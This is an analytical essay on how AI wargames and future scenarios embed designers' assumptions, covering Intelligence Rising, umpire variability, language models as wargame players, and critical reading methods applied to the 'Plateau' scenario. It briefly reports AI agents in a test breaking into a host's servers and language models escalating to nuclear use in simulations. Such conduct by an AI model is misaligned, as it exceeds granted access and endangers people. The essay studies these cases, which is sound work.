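| Recurring outcome | What in the game made it more likely |
|---|---|
| Governments react slowly | Research advances every turn without using a policy action, but a government has only two actions for all its other business. |
| Teams deceive one another | The rules allow secret actions. |
| Teams hoard power | Soft, hard and cyber power all count towards victory. |
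| Nationalisation is easier in China | Facilitators make the US team pass extra tests. |
| American strategy keeps changing | A die helps to decide an American election every second turn. |
| A few actors control the future of AI | Only governments and companies that can build or directly regulate advanced AI have teams. |

Gruetzemacher and colleagues say openly that they designed the game so that companies would race ahead and cause problems unless governments acted early.

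A rule that makes an outcome likely may still be accurate. Congress probably would resist the nationalisation of Microsoft. But the evidence for this has to come from American politics, because the games' results only reflect what the facilitators already believed. For example, the designers made AI progress faster than they expected, partly to open participants' minds and partly so that the world would still look familiar at the end. By 2024 they thought the faster pace had been closer to reality than their own estimates. They learned this by watching the AI industry and could not have learned it by running more games.

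The small cast is harder to defend on these grounds. In early, unstructured versions, the designers added other teams and found that those without advanced research or the power to regulate it had few moves and rarely affected the outcome. That finding supports a forecast about power, but it doesn't show that such groups lack standing. The game records what happens to them mainly through its list of concerns and the stability score.

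Players also made choices that the rules didn't dictate. In almost every game, the facilitator explicitly offered the team with radically transformative AI the option of waiting. No team delayed because of imminent safety concerns, even though many players knew a lot about the dangers. This result is evidence about people as well as rules. However, teams often reached radically transformative AI on the final turn, so they had no later turn in which to deploy a safer system, whereas a real company could wait until the next year. Facilitators could test how much this matters by not telling players when the game will end.

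In the few games with an agreement to slow down or to develop AI jointly, the facilitator could secretly ask each party whether it would comply or try to cheat, and indicate how easy cheating would be given the effort put into verification. Usually at least one party with a lot of research capacity cheated. The players made this choice themselves, but being asked may have given them the idea. They might have cheated less if it had used up one of their team's two policy actions. Cheating by at least one party can also be likely even when each party is unlikely to cheat. If each of four parties independently had a 25% chance of cheating, at least one would cheat in 68% of games (1 − 0.75⁴).

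The results also depend on who plays. The facilitators report that a change from a Democratic to a Republican president tended to end badly for the world, while China acted "relatively rationally". They add that how badly it ended depended on how players portrayed the new president, and that even American players found it hard to switch from one party's president to the other's. Participants were mostly young, well educated and from Europe or North America, and five of the games took place at conferences of the effective altruism movement, which takes a strong interest in AI risk. The pattern may therefore partly reflect what such people expect of Republicans.

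The paper itself lists most of these weaknesses. The same three people designed the game, ran it, supplied the evidence and helped write the paper, and they regularly exchanged lessons, so their impressions aren't independent. They filled in report forms for only 17 of the 43 games. The game also leaves out start-ups, which came to lead much of the field. Gruetzemacher and colleagues describe it as mainly educational and would like other teams to build and run their own versions. Many of these limitations hardly matter for teaching people how a race might feel, but they matter more for the paper's advice to governments, such as to explore nationalisation early.

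### A treaty and a six-sided die

An umpire could also use dice to decide whether a treaty survives. Suppose, in an invented game, that a treaty has to pass a die roll in each of three rounds. An umpire who distrusts treaties lets it pass only on a 5 or 6, so its probability of surviving the game is (1/3)³ = 1/27, or about 4%. An umpire who trusts treaties more lets it pass on anything from 3 to 6, which raises the probability to (2/3)³ = 8/27, or about 30%.

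Over 43 games, the distrustful umpire would see one or two treaties survive and the other about thirteen. These survival rates are just the umpires' own probability estimates, cubed. Yet both umpires could truthfully report that "treaties usually fail", and a reader might mistake this for the result of 43 experiments on international cooperation.

Even under the more trusting umpire's rule, a treaty will probably fail before the game ends, because it has to survive three rounds. It would need about a 79% chance in each round to have an even chance of lasting the game. Turn length therefore matters as much as the die. If the designer splits the same period into six rounds and keeps the rule of 3 to 6, the treaty's chance of survival drops from 30% to 9%, even though the umpire's opinion of treaties hasn't changed.

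The word "fail" also contains a value judgment. With the more generous rule, the treaty survives 1.4 rounds on average, or almost three years if each round lasted two years. Someone who wanted time for safety research might call that a success, while someone who would feel safe only under a permanent ban would call it a failure. The umpire would probably use the second person's definition in the notes without saying so.

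### The same moves under another umpire

Real umpires make subtler judgments than this, and wargamers have disagreed for two centuries about how much freedom to give them. In the 1820s, players of the Prussian game Kriegsspiel settled moves with tables and dice. By the 1870s, many umpires used their own judgment instead because the rules were too slow. *Thumb on the scale* (Epstein, 2026) measured how much this choice matters by having different umpires rule on the same moves with the same dice.

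The exercise is about a July 2026 incident in which AI agents taking an OpenAI test broke into the servers of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Seven roles, including the lab, a regulator and outside investigators, follow a fixed script. Nine games of 42 moves each gave 378 moves to rule on. For each move, the player states the odds of success, the umpire turns them into a target number, and a roll of a 20-sided die decides whether the move succeeds.

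In one case, a player claimed a 60% chance of success and the die showed 10. The rulebook set the target at 9 and added 2 to the roll, so the move succeeded. Gemini 3.1 Pro, a Google model that could set any target, set it at 12 and added nothing to the roll, so the same move failed.

Epstein found that the umpire's freedom to set the numbers affected outcomes more than the choice of language model did. When a model could only adjust the rulebook's number, running it again on the same moves changed 3% to 6% of the outcomes. When it set the number itself, a second run changed 14% to 16%. Switching to another company's model changed only about three percentage points more of the outcomes than rerunning the same model.

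A panel of four language models reversed 40 of the rulebook's rulings, turning 24 failures into successes and 16 successes into failures. Because these changes largely cancelled out, the number of successful moves rose only from 271 to 279, and an organiser who checked only the overall success rate would have missed most of them. The panel members also expressed little doubt, and none reported less than 56% confidence in any ruling.

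Whether such changes affect a conclusion depends partly on how many rulings it rests on. The original exercise had four findings. The last column gives the lowest and highest counts across all the other umpires and repeat runs.

| Finding | Rulings behind it | Games in which it occurred, under the rulebook | Under other umpires |
|---|---|---|---|
| A condition on releasing future AI agents is adopted | 190 | 9 of 9 | 8 to 9 |
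| The lab gives outside investigators access | 76 | 3 of 9 | 2 to 3 |
| New AI agents resume their predecessors' work | 15 | 6 of 9 | 6 to 9 |
| Investigators admit a weakness in their evidence | 11 | 8 of 9 | 7 to 8 |

The claim that new agents resume the old ones' work is the least stable, and every model that Epstein reran gave a different count from before. The last finding rests on even fewer rulings but barely changed, so a small number of rulings suggests that a finding may be unstable but doesn't reliably show that it is.

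Nobody knows which rulings were right, and no human umpires took part. The players also followed a script, so reversing an early ruling couldn't change their later moves. In a real game it could, and the differences might grow.

### Language models as players

Language models can also make the moves. *Shall We Play a Game?* (Matlin, Mahajan and colleagues, 2025) reviews 100 studies of AI in wargames and classifies games partly by how much creative freedom players and umpires have. Chess gives an umpire no freedom, while Intelligence Rising gives players and umpires a great deal. Older computer players needed a fixed list of moves, but a language model can invent a move, argue for it and rule on another player's. War Room (2026) reports that a few seminars at the US Army War College used language models to speed up rulings, after earlier games with strict rules had produced mixed results.

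The first studies of language-model players caused alarm. Stanford HAI's *Escalation Risks LLMs Military Diplomatic Contexts* (2024) summarises a 2024 study in which all five models tested escalated conflicts, in some cases to nuclear weapons. Those models are now long out of date, but newer ones seemed no less prone to escalate when Kenneth Payne had them play two fictional nuclear powers. *Shall we play a game?* (Payne, 2026) calls the results "sobering".

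League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, report that tactical nuclear weapons came into use in 95% of Payne's simulations. They expected something similar from their own game, in which two nuclear powers, Red and Blue, have a long-standing border dispute. They tried three versions:

1. The players set their own goals. They avoided war, though there were some nuclear demonstrations.
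2. Red also received new tactical nuclear weapons. The players again avoided war, this time without demonstrations.
3. Red received an explicit objective, to resolve the dispute on its own terms. The players used nuclear weapons.

League and Dawson ran each version only a few times, which is too few for a precise estimate but enough to show that their game differs from Payne's. If every run had a 95% chance of nuclear use, three runs in a row without it would happen about once in 8,000 attempts.

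It isn't enough to explain the difference. Ankit Panda and Andrew Reddie, writing in War on the Rocks, had blamed language models' training texts, which contain far more about coercion and deterrence than about calming a crisis. League and Dawson suspect the objectives that designers give the models. But their game also let players write their own moves, while Payne's offered a menu, and League and Dawson say they don't know which change mattered. Both explanations could be partly right, since a model might have learned many ways to threaten a rival but use them only when told to win.

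Red's objective was also a value judgment, because the phrase "on its own terms" makes a compromise a failure, however many lives it saves. The headline "AI chooses nuclear war" would omit that a person had first told the AI what to count as a good outcome.

### A very reasonable Russia

In an exercise at George Mason University, described in *Playing the Adversary* (Wolfe, 2026), the instructions may have had the opposite effect. In November 2025, 15 defence attachés and senior officers from NATO countries played against ChatGPT 4.0, which was already an old model. ChatGPT played Russia, which in the scenario had anchored a drilling platform in Norwegian waters near Svalbard under naval escort. The game lasted five turns and covered about 24 hours.

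The model's instructions gave weights to Russian institutions, the largest to Putin's regime, and required it to weigh Russia's priorities before each decision. They also included a penalty for escalation, based on the average risk of NATO retaliation, Chinese disapproval and unrest at home. The weights could change during play. For instance, the Ministry of Defence's weight rose by 0.1 if NATO used force.

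The AI-run Russia was inventive. When Norway tried to board the platform, Russia sent armed coast guard vessels, protested to the UN Security Council, banned exports of Arctic crude oil, released staged footage that made Norway look like the aggressor and began covert underwater operations. This divided the allies. Some wanted to press on, while others feared losing the argument in public. But Russia never made a direct nuclear threat or did anything out of proportion. It once proposed an Arctic environmental conference, which didn't seem to serve any particular Russian goal.

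Experts on Russia found this too logical and measured. Wolfe says the likely reasons are that the escalation penalty rewarded caution and that general-purpose language models tend to produce reasonable, consensus-style answers. The exercise had only one version, so its results can't separate the two effects. A second run without the penalty would have helped to do so.

Wolfe recommends giving future versions a profile of the leader, with triggers such as a perceived humiliation that makes Russia take more risks. This might be more realistic, but the designer's view of Putin would then determine how Russia behaves in the game, and nobody could cite the game as evidence that humiliating Russia is dangerous. The exercise measured realism by having attachés and experts judge whether the AI's behaviour was plausible, so an AI that correctly predicted something they didn't expect would probably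 have received a poor mark.

### Are language models worth playing with?

Margo Cohen thinks language models should stay out of serious games altogether. *Don't Hold Your Breath on AI-Driven Wargaming* (Cohen, 2026) argues that good wargames study how people reach decisions more than who wins. Human players forget things, hold grudges and want to survive, which helps a game resemble a real conflict. A language model has read far more than any official and may treat the game as a puzzle with a best answer. Panda and Reddie likewise call the results of wargames "fundamentally, human data".

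This is a good argument against using a model's moves to predict what a president would do. It is weaker when the exercise is meant to test whether a rule affects the outcome, or how an AI adviser would behave in a crisis. League and Dawson think governments will increasingly use AI to inform security decisions, in which case exercises need to include it.

The main advantage of language models is that they can play the same game many times. Human wargames are expensive, and CSIS's *It Is Time to Democratize Wargaming Using Generative AI* also calls them opaque. Human players remember the last game, have good and bad days, and don't have time for dozens of sessions. According to League and Dawson, most of the self-described analytic wargames they have reviewed lack adequate statistics and enough baseline runs for comparison. They think even a well-funded programme couldn't run the full set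 of experiments with human players.

Some recent studies use this advantage to change one thing at a time. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), two fictional countries compete for a resource called "oranium", and every model receives the same history of nine escalating rounds. The model chooses only the tenth move, on a scale from 0 (do nothing) to 10 (launch nuclear weapons). Only the language of the instructions differs between versions, so if a model launches more often in one language, its earlier moves can't be the reason. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) repeats its questions with the answers in a random order and adds framing sentences to otherwise identical scenarios. *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026) studies features that matter in theories of international relations, such as how long the players expect the game to last and whether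 they can communicate, and doesn't mainly aim to show that models behave like states.

### Changing one thing and playing again

Organisers of human games can use the same approach to find out whether a conclusion depends on a rule, a role or an umpire:

1. Record every move, die roll and ruling, with the umpire's reason, and publish the record.
2. Ask a second umpire to rule on the same moves and rolls without seeing the first set of rulings.
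3. Play the game again with one rule or role changed.
4. Play the unchanged version again too, to see how much the results vary by chance.
5. Compare the conclusions, and not only how often moves succeed.

Asking a second umpire is the easiest of these tests because it needs no new players. If the facilitators of Intelligence Rising logged each policy action, one of them could rule on another's games, and any differences over nationalisation or safety would show up. Changing a rule requires a new game, in which, for example, cheating on a treaty uses up an action, or a fifth team plays a parliament, a union or a country that hosts data centres. If treaties lasted longer under the new rule, the original finding about cooperation would have depended partly on the old one. The comparison wouldn't show which version was more realistic, but it would give readers a specific assumption to debate.

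The number of games this takes depends mostly on the size of the effect. The difference between the two treaty dice is very large, from 4% to 30%, and an organiser would need between 30 and 40 games with each for an 80% chance of detecting it by the usual statistical standard. If a new rule raised the chance of survival only from 50% to 60%, the organiser would need nearly 400 games with the old rule and as many with the new one. Intelligence Rising ran 43 games in just under four years, and at that rate the two sets together would take about 70 years.

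Reusing the same moves and dice, as Epstein did, reduces the number of games needed because it removes some of the luck. Even so, nine games were too few to confirm the three-point difference between the two companies' models. A handful of human games can therefore reveal a rule that changes almost everything, but not one with a moderate effect, so organisers should be wary of concluding that a rule made no difference.

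Language models could play 800 games quickly, but we would learn less from them than from 800 games with different people. Running one model a thousand times is more like interviewing one official a thousand times, which gives a very precise picture of that official's views alone. Using several models helps a little, though they have learned from many of the same texts.

A reasonable compromise is to have language models play many versions first, then use the scarce human games to test the rules that seem to change the outcome. This could miss rules that affect only people. For example, having to sign a launch order might affect players like those who felt a "crushing responsibility" in RAND's game, but not a language model.

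## Questioning a scenario's text and writing alternatives

Readers can't replay a written scenario with one rule changed, as organisers can with a game, but they can question its text and write a different ending. Three established methods help with the questioning. Werner Ulrich's critical systems heuristics is a list of questions about whose interests, power and knowledge a plan takes into account. Sohail Inayatullah's causal layered analysis is a way to examine the causes, worldviews and metaphors behind the headlines. With Carol Bacchi's method, readers work back from a proposed policy to the problem it presupposes.

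### The Plateau and its two endings

"The Plateau" is convenient for trying these methods because both its assumptions and the working method behind it are published. It is one of five scenarios, each with two endings, that the Centre for Future Generations released in July 2025. Özcan, Juijn and colleagues (2025), in *Advanced AI*, state four assumptions at the start: extra computing power brings sharply diminishing returns, AI agents struggle with long tasks, businesses adopt AI slowly, and investors lose enthusiasm.

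In the story, companies are short of good training data by late 2026, and progress has flattened. Smaller models that run on phones and laptops become popular, and communities adapt them to their own languages. In early 2027 the leading company, FrontierAI, gambles on one last training run with five times more computing power than any public model has used.

In the ending "A Bright Winter", the run brings only modest gains. AI stocks crash and many start-ups fold, but AI remains cheap and useful, and people have time to adapt. In "Decentralised Mayhem", the run succeeds. Four months later an American company, OmniAI, matches the result and releases its model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, so anyone can run and modify the model. By December 2027 a research collective has broken the protections against misuse. Hackers overwhelm small companies and local governments, people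 lose trust in digital news, and governments ban the open publication of large models.

AI progress didn't flatten in 2026, so the Plateau already looks weak as a forecast. It is still a good example, because its value judgments don't depend on its dates.

Careful reading reveals two things before any method is needed. "Decentralised Mayhem" seems to break the first stated assumption, since a bigger training run does get past the ceiling. The two endings also differ in whether that run works, which nobody in the story decides. In *AI 2027*, a vote at least determines which ending follows. A reader of the Plateau might conclude that things go well when AI falls short and badly when it succeeds, whatever governments do.

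### Twelve questions about who counts

Every plan leaves out most of the world. Ulrich calls the choice of what to include a boundary judgment. Ulrich and Reynolds (2020), in *Critical Systems Heuristics*, write that this choice is unavoidable but favours some people over others once anyone acts on the plan. Their twelve questions, paraphrased here, fall into four groups.

| Group | Who is involved? | What is at stake for them? | What is the main difficulty? |
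|---|---|---|---|
| Motivation | Who benefits? | What is the purpose? | What counts as success? |
| Power | Who makes the decisions? | Which resources do they control? | What lies outside their control? |
| Knowledge | Who provides expertise? | Which knowledge and skills count? | What is supposed to guarantee success? |
| Legitimacy | Who speaks for people who are harmed but not involved? | What chance do those people have to express their interests and free themselves from the plan's worldview? | What room is there to reconcile different worldviews? |

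The reader answers each question twice, once for what is and once for what ought to be. BetterEvaluation's *Critical system heuristics* therefore counts 24 questions. The procedure has four steps:

1. Choose the "system" to examine, such as a plan, an organisation or an imagined society.
2. Answer the "ought" questions, usually starting with the purpose and who should benefit from it.
3. Answer the "is" questions from the text.
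4. Compare the two sets of answers, then compare them with other people's.

Ulrich and Reynolds say many people find it easier to begin with "ought". Starting there also partly answers the objection that analysts bring their own values. When Reynolds evaluated three rural planning projects in Botswana, he first wrote down his own ideal, in which the rural poor, future generations and non-human nature benefit, and the people who share the land make the decisions. Anyone who disagreed with his evaluation could see what he had measured the projects against. An analyst could still choose an ideal that every project would fail, so it helps if the people affected write down theirs too. Ulrich says in *A Brief Introduction to Critical Systems Heuristics (CSH)* that the method is for ordinary people as well as professionals.

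Suppose the system is everyday AI in "A Bright Winter". The measure of success is access. By 2029, AI "feels truly democratised" because it is widely available and part of daily life. In the "ought" column, many people would write that a technology is democratic when the public has a say in how it is used, but nobody in this ending votes on AI. Under power, you would list the biggest companies, which have close ties to business and government and are the only ones sure to survive the crash, although new start-ups appear in 2028.

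The questions about legitimacy reveal more hidden judgments. In "A Bright Winter", cybercrime has risen, but large enterprises and essential services have strong defences. The authors don't mention small firms here, though these are among the main victims in the other ending. Shortly before the endings divide, the authors describe new AI companions as more addictive than ever. "A Bright Winter" then lists digital companions with tens of millions of users among the ways AI improves everyday life, so heavy use has changed from a worry into a sign of success. Some people in the story doubt that automation makes life better, but they discuss this at dinner parties and nothing comes of it.

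A reader can also treat the writing of the scenarios as the system to question. The Centre for Future Generations consulted 20 experts from universities, civil society and government, and excluded people with direct ties to industry to keep the group independent of commercial interests. The group included Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project and Jeff Alstott of RAND. Consulting people who know the subject makes sense, but it also means that an assumption shared by several scenario sets may have come from the same few people. The listed affiliations include no union, consumer group or association of small firms. The Centre acknowledges that some perspectives may be underrepresented.

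These answers don't prove that the Centre drew its boundaries in the wrong place. Ulrich, in i2Insights' *Assessing assumptions about boundaries with critical systems heuristics* (2022), treats the choice of boundaries as a matter of legitimacy that people should settle democratically once they can see what a claim leaves out. That works better for a government's plan than for a think tank's scenarios, which nobody votes on. Readers of scenarios can at least ask for the missing people to take part next time.

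### From headlines to metaphors

Critical systems heuristics is good at finding people who have been left out but less good at finding an outlook that everyone in the room shares. *Causal Layered Analysis* (Inayatullah, 1998) looks for shared outlooks by dividing an issue into four layers. The top layer, the "litany", consists of the headlines and trends that everyone repeats. Below it are social causes, then the worldview that makes those causes seem natural, and finally the myths and metaphors that give the worldview its emotional force. Each layer suggests a different solution and different people to carry it out.

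Participants in a 1993 workshop in Thailand applied the layers to Bangkok's traffic. The right-hand column does the same for the Plateau.

| Layer | Bangkok's traffic | The Plateau |
|---|---|---|
| Litany | Traffic and pollution are bad, so the city should hire transport consultants. | AI runs out of data, AI stocks crash and ransomware spreads. |
| Social causes | There are too few roads, so the city should build more. | Training methods don't generalise, a trade war raises costs, and nobody can recall published weights. |
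| Worldview | People believe that the city and the West are best, so Thailand should decentralise its economy. | Progress means more capable AI, countries compete to lead, and the public are mostly customers. |
| Myth and metaphor | Thailand needs new stories about what it means to be Thai, including local self-reliance. | AI has a winter, or it is a genie that won't go back into its bottle. |

The reader moves down through the layers and then back up, because a new metaphor is useful only if it leads to a different policy. "AI winter" is an established term for a period when funding and interest collapse, so adding "bright" implies that a slowdown would normally be bad news. Winters also come and go without anyone deciding that they should, and in this ending investors return in 2028. With a genie, people can only choose whether to open the bottle, so voters have little to do under either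 metaphor.

An alternative metaphor is a fallow field, which a farmer rests on purpose and sows again when the soil has recovered. If a pause in AI is like that, somebody has to decide when it starts and ends. A government might use the quiet years to agree on where AI belongs in schools and hospitals, which nobody does in "A Bright Winter".

This kind of reading can easily go too far. The word "winter" may be there only because everyone in the field uses it, and the people who worry about the genie are campaigners in the story. One safeguard is to check whether the plot fits the metaphor. Here it does, since the future depends on how a training run turns out, much as a harvest depends on the weather.

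Two readers may also put the same idea in different layers. Inayatullah thinks that arguing about this defeats the purpose, which is to help people think of new possibilities. Such disagreement is fine in a workshop, but it makes the layers weak evidence of what an author believes. The name of the deepest layer can also mislead. *Myth in CLA* proposes two Chinese terms for it, one meaning "core belief" and the other "heroic myth", and readers will look for different things depending on which meaning they have in mind.

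Inayatullah describes a less successful case, in which senior managers at an Australian university analysed a cut in their funding. They found it nearly impossible to think outside the administrative and capitalist outlook on which all their jobs depended, though they still produced some useful scenarios, including a virtual university. AI company employees might have the same difficulty with a scenario in which nobody needs their product, so it is worth including someone with less to lose.

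### Reading the policies backwards

Bacchi's starting point is narrower. What people propose to do about something shows what they think needs to change. Bacchi (2012), in *Introducing the ‘What’s the Problem Represented to be?’ approach*, gives the example of training courses meant to improve women's chances of promotion. The courses imply that women lack training, and so not, for instance, that their managers are prejudiced. Bacchi's six questions are, in plainer words:

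1. What problem does the proposal imply?
2. What does this view of the problem take for granted?
3. How did people come to see the problem this way?
4. What does this view leave unquestioned, and how else could people think about the problem?
5. What effects does it have on what people discuss, how they see themselves and how they live?
6. Where did people produce, spread and defend this view, and how could others challenge it?

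Readers should then ask the same questions about their own proposals. Bacchi (2021) describes the method as a work in progress and now counts seven forms of questioning.

"Decentralised Mayhem" contains several policies to start from. Public campaigns teach citizens to recognise AI scams, which implies that the problem is citizens' ignorance. The EU turns its cybersecurity agency into a police force with emergency powers, which implies that criminals are too fast for the existing authorities. The US, the EU and China ban the open publication of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, which implies that the problem is open publication. No policy implies that the problem is a company releasing a dangerous product and leaving others to pay for the damage. Özcan and colleagues come close to this view when they write that small firms resent having to buy protection from an industry that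 created its own market, but no government in the story makes an AI developer pay.

The Centre's method counts an open model as powerful only if its training took more than 10²⁷ operations, ten times the level at which the ban begins. So the ban covers models that the Centre wouldn't call powerful, which makes openness look like the problem even in less capable models. The authors may just have picked a round number. They also write that governments passed these laws "hastily", which doesn't sound like approval. But this ending offers no other response.

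Rönnblom and Edwards (2025), drawing on their experience of teaching and reviewing, report in *A critical explanation of uses of Carol Bacchi's WPR approach* that researchers often get the method's first question wrong by listing the problems a document names instead of working out which problems its solutions imply. In "Decentralised Mayhem", the named problem is cybercrime, and a reader who stopped there would miss the question of who pays.

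Rönnblom and Edwards also explain that Bacchi's approach deliberately takes no political position, which fits poorly with the aims of many feminists who use it. The same restraint matters here because exposing a premise does not refute it. The method shows that no developer pays, but anyone who thinks developers should pay needs a further argument. OmniAI's defenders could answer, perhaps rightly, that liability would end the free releases on which public services depend, and that teaching people to spot scams is cheap and works against every kind of fraud.

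### Six assumptions and their rivals

Readers can find the story's most important omission only in the Centre's account of its method. The team started with 25 factors and kept nine, including whether AI can automate AI research and whether powerful open models exist. Treating each as either true or false gave 2⁹ = 512 combinations. The team discarded those it considered inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant, and grouped the rest.

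One of its rules left out futures in which powerful open models exist without large-scale misuse, "not because it is unlikely" but because misuse matters more for policy. Like ruling out one pair of outcomes in the British set, this removes a quarter of the combinations. (The code printed beside the rule seems to describe the opposite case, in which protections fail, but the explanation in words is clear.)

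The Centre can reasonably defend this choice. It states the choice openly, it wanted to keep the number of scenarios manageable, and a government needs to prepare for misuse more than for good outcomes. But a government might also use the set to decide whether to ban open models. It would then see futures in which powerful open models do harm, and none in which people benefit from them without large-scale misuse.

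The table brings together the main findings. Its last column gives a view that informed people could defend.

| Assumption | Where it appears | Kind | Found by | Serious rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More computing power soon stops helping much. | Baseline assumptions | Empirical, stated | Ordinary reading | New training methods keep progress going. |
| AI is "democratised" when most people can use it. | Last lines of "A Bright Winter" | Normative, in loaded wording | Boundary questions | It is democratic when people have a say in its use. |
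| Popular AI companions improve life. | "A Bright Winter" | Normative, in a list of benefits | Boundary questions | Dependence is harmful even when people choose it. |
| The pace of AI is something that happens to society. | The title and the fork in the plot | Partly empirical, partly about authority | Layers | Societies can choose the pace and should decide together. |
| Citizens and police should deal with the damage. | Policies in "Decentralised Mayhem" | Normative, presupposed | Bacchi's questions | Developers should pay for damage their releases cause. |
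| Policymakers need to see powerful open models only when people misuse them. | Account of the method | Normative, an omission | Reading the method | They also need to see what a ban would cost. |

The methods overlap somewhat. Bacchi's fourth question, about what a proposal leaves unquestioned, could also have led a reader to the missing small firms. But the boundary questions make the firms hard to overlook, because the reader has to write a name beside "harmed but not involved". The layers led to the winter metaphor, which isn't tied to a victim or policy. Only Bacchi's method has the reader treat an apparently sensible public campaign as evidence of what somebody thinks has gone wrong.

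A row in the table may not affect which ending a reader prefers. The replacement test shows, for example, that "A Bright Winter" looks much worse to someone who thinks democracy requires that people have a say, while someone who cares mostly about avoiding cyberattacks will prefer it to the other ending under either definition of democracy.

The Centre for Future Generations also declined to estimate how likely its scenarios are, yet a key takeaway on its website is that "Non-disruptive AI scenarios are unlikely". Its reason is that existing AI is already enough to change work and culture. The takeaway may well be true, but it is a forecast, and readers should check it as one.

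### Comparing three AI narratives

The same kind of questioning also works for comparing texts. *The Stories We Govern By*, by Ninell Oldenburg and Gleb Papyshev, compares one manifesto from each of three camps. *The Problem*, by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), represents people who fear human extinction. The investor Marc Andreessen's *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* represents those who want faster progress. The research philosophy of the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR) represents critics of the harm AI does now.

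They compared the texts on four dimensions: the future each author wants, the social order and its winners and losers, the role of science and technology, and how much people can still change.

| | MIRI | Andreessen | DAIR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Desired future | Humanity survives | Growth and abundance | Technology serves marginalised communities |
| Who loses | Everyone, if superintelligence is misaligned | Everyone, if regulators hold back builders | People whom technology already exploits |
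| Science and technology | Powerful and possibly fatal | The solution to every material problem | Political, and sometimes better left unbuilt |
| What can change the outcome | A global "off switch" | Free markets | Community action and shared power |

Oldenburg and Papyshev find that all three texts treat the future as largely fixed unless people adopt the author's remedy. This shows that authors who disagree about nearly everything can use the same form of argument to make other remedies look pointless. Only DAIR makes refusing to build a technology a central option.

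"Deterministic" may be too strong, though, since any warning has this form, and a warning can be correct. The label fits DAIR least well because DAIR explicitly challenges such narratives, as Oldenburg and Papyshev acknowledge. They call DAIR deterministic because it claims that AI will reproduce existing inequalities unless people resist. Another reader could take the same sentence as evidence that DAIR believes people can act.

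Oldenburg and Papyshev call their analysis a snapshot. One text can't represent a whole camp, and they don't try to explain how such ideas reach policymakers. They also propose a "pragmatic" approach in which governments test policies on a small scale and revise them as evidence comes in. This approach depends partly on the possibility that AI failures will be visible and correctable before they become catastrophic, which MIRI denies. Oldenburg and Papyshev discuss this objection but don't resolve it.

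They report no figure for how often two people labelled a passage in the same way. Such a figure would help, but its meaning depends on how much agreement chance would produce. Suppose two readers each decide whether 100 sentences contain a value judgment, and they agree on 80. If each finds one in half of the sentences, they would agree on about 50 by chance. A standard measure called kappa divides their improvement over chance by the largest improvement possible, which here gives (0.80 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.6. But if each finds a value judgment in 90 sentences, they would agree on about 82 by chance (0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82), so agreeing on 80 is slightly worse than chance.

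Kappa also can't measure agreement about omissions, because there is no sentence to label. Two readers could agree perfectly about every line of "A Bright Winter" and both fail to notice that the small firms are missing. It is more useful to have readers list omissions separately, then combine the lists and ask the authors about anything that appears on only one.

In all three methods, disagreement between readers doesn't count as a failure. Ulrich and Reynolds say nobody can claim to have the single right answers, and Inayatullah wants a dialogue between layers. That is reasonable if the aim is to start a discussion. But anyone who says a scenario "contains" a hidden assumption is making a stronger claim, and should be able to point to the passage, plot event or rule that supports it.

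There is little evidence that these methods help their users. Inayatullah's workshops led to new scenarios, but he reports on them himself and doesn't compare them with workshops that used another method. A more concrete example comes from the Centre, whose team had assumed that an AI arms race would lead to open conflict. Outside reviewers suggested that countries might instead settle into a long, tense rivalry, and the Centre published both endings.

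### Working backwards from another goal

A critic who dislikes a scenario's ending can write a better one by backcasting from a different goal. The writer describes the goal precisely, asks what must have happened just before it, and repeats the question until the chain reaches the present. CIO Wiki credits the term to John Robinson in 1982. In *Futures under glass*, Robinson (1990) proposed the method for national environmental and development problems over 20 to 100 years. Two years of AI policy falls outside that proposed use, but the steps are the same.

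For a fair comparison with the original, the rival ending should keep the technical events and change only people's decisions. Suppose the goal is that in mid-2029 anyone can still download a powerful AI model, and a small shop is as well protected against AI attacks as a bank. Starting from "Decentralised Mayhem", the chain might run backwards like this:

1. Mid-2029: powerful open models are still available, and small firms have good defences.
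2. Summer 2028: a research collective breaks OmniAI's protections, as in the original. Attacks increase, but most are aimed at flaws that defenders have already repaired.
3. Spring 2028: OmniAI publishes its model and pays into a fund that gives small firms and town councils free protection and compensates victims.
4. Late 2027: OmniAI gives the finished model to security teams six months before anyone else.
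5. Mid-2027: European governments, which use open models in public services, refuse to buy from developers that won't accept these two conditions.

The ending, told forwards, might read as follows. OmniAI's managers complain about the delay but want the European contracts. Over the winter, security teams use the new model to find thousands of flaws in the software that shops, clinics and councils rely on, and volunteers help install the repairs. When hackers get an unprotected version, a few towns that ignored the warnings lose their records for weeks. The fund pays those towns, its first annual report names the software firms that were slowest to help, and Parliament raises the levy.

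The Centre left out this kind of future, provided the damage stays below its definition of large-scale misuse. That definition requires more than a million deaths, more than 100 billion in economic damage, or a change of more than 3% in election results. It is itself a value judgment, since a series of attacks that cost 90 billion would not count.

The rival ending has weak points too. Security teams may not find the flaws in six months, small councils are often slow to install updates, and OmniAI might decide that free publication is no longer profitable. The ending fails if these factual doubts are justified. It also rests on a value judgment, that open models are worth some extra crime, and Bacchi would point out that a levy treats the problem as one of unpaid bills. People who become dependent on their AI companions get no more attention than in the original.

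Someone who puts security first would start from another goal, such as a world in which no powerful model leaves a supervised data centre. They would work backwards to a ban before OmniAI trains its model, and then ask how public services would manage without the model. Writing both endings shows more clearly than criticism alone what each side would have to give up.

### Collecting disagreement

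One person writing two endings will probably write the one they prefer better. A group can reduce this bias with a policy Delphi, a method devised by Murray Turoff, who edited *The Delphi Method* with Harold Linstone. In an ordinary Delphi, experts answer questions anonymously over several rounds and see a summary of the group's answers after each, usually to move them toward agreement. Turoff intended the policy Delphi to bring out the strongest opposing positions and the reasons for them.

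A policy Delphi on the Plateau could go through these steps:

1. Choose people who are likely to disagree, including some whom the policy would affect.
2. Give them a specific proposal, such as banning the open publication of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and let them add others.
3. Ask them to rate separately how desirable and how feasible each proposal is, how important the issue is, and how confident they are in the facts behind their answers.
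4. Send everyone the spread of ratings and the best reasons on each side, without names.
5. Ask what would change their minds, then let them revise their ratings.
6. Report the positions that remain, with the reasons for each.

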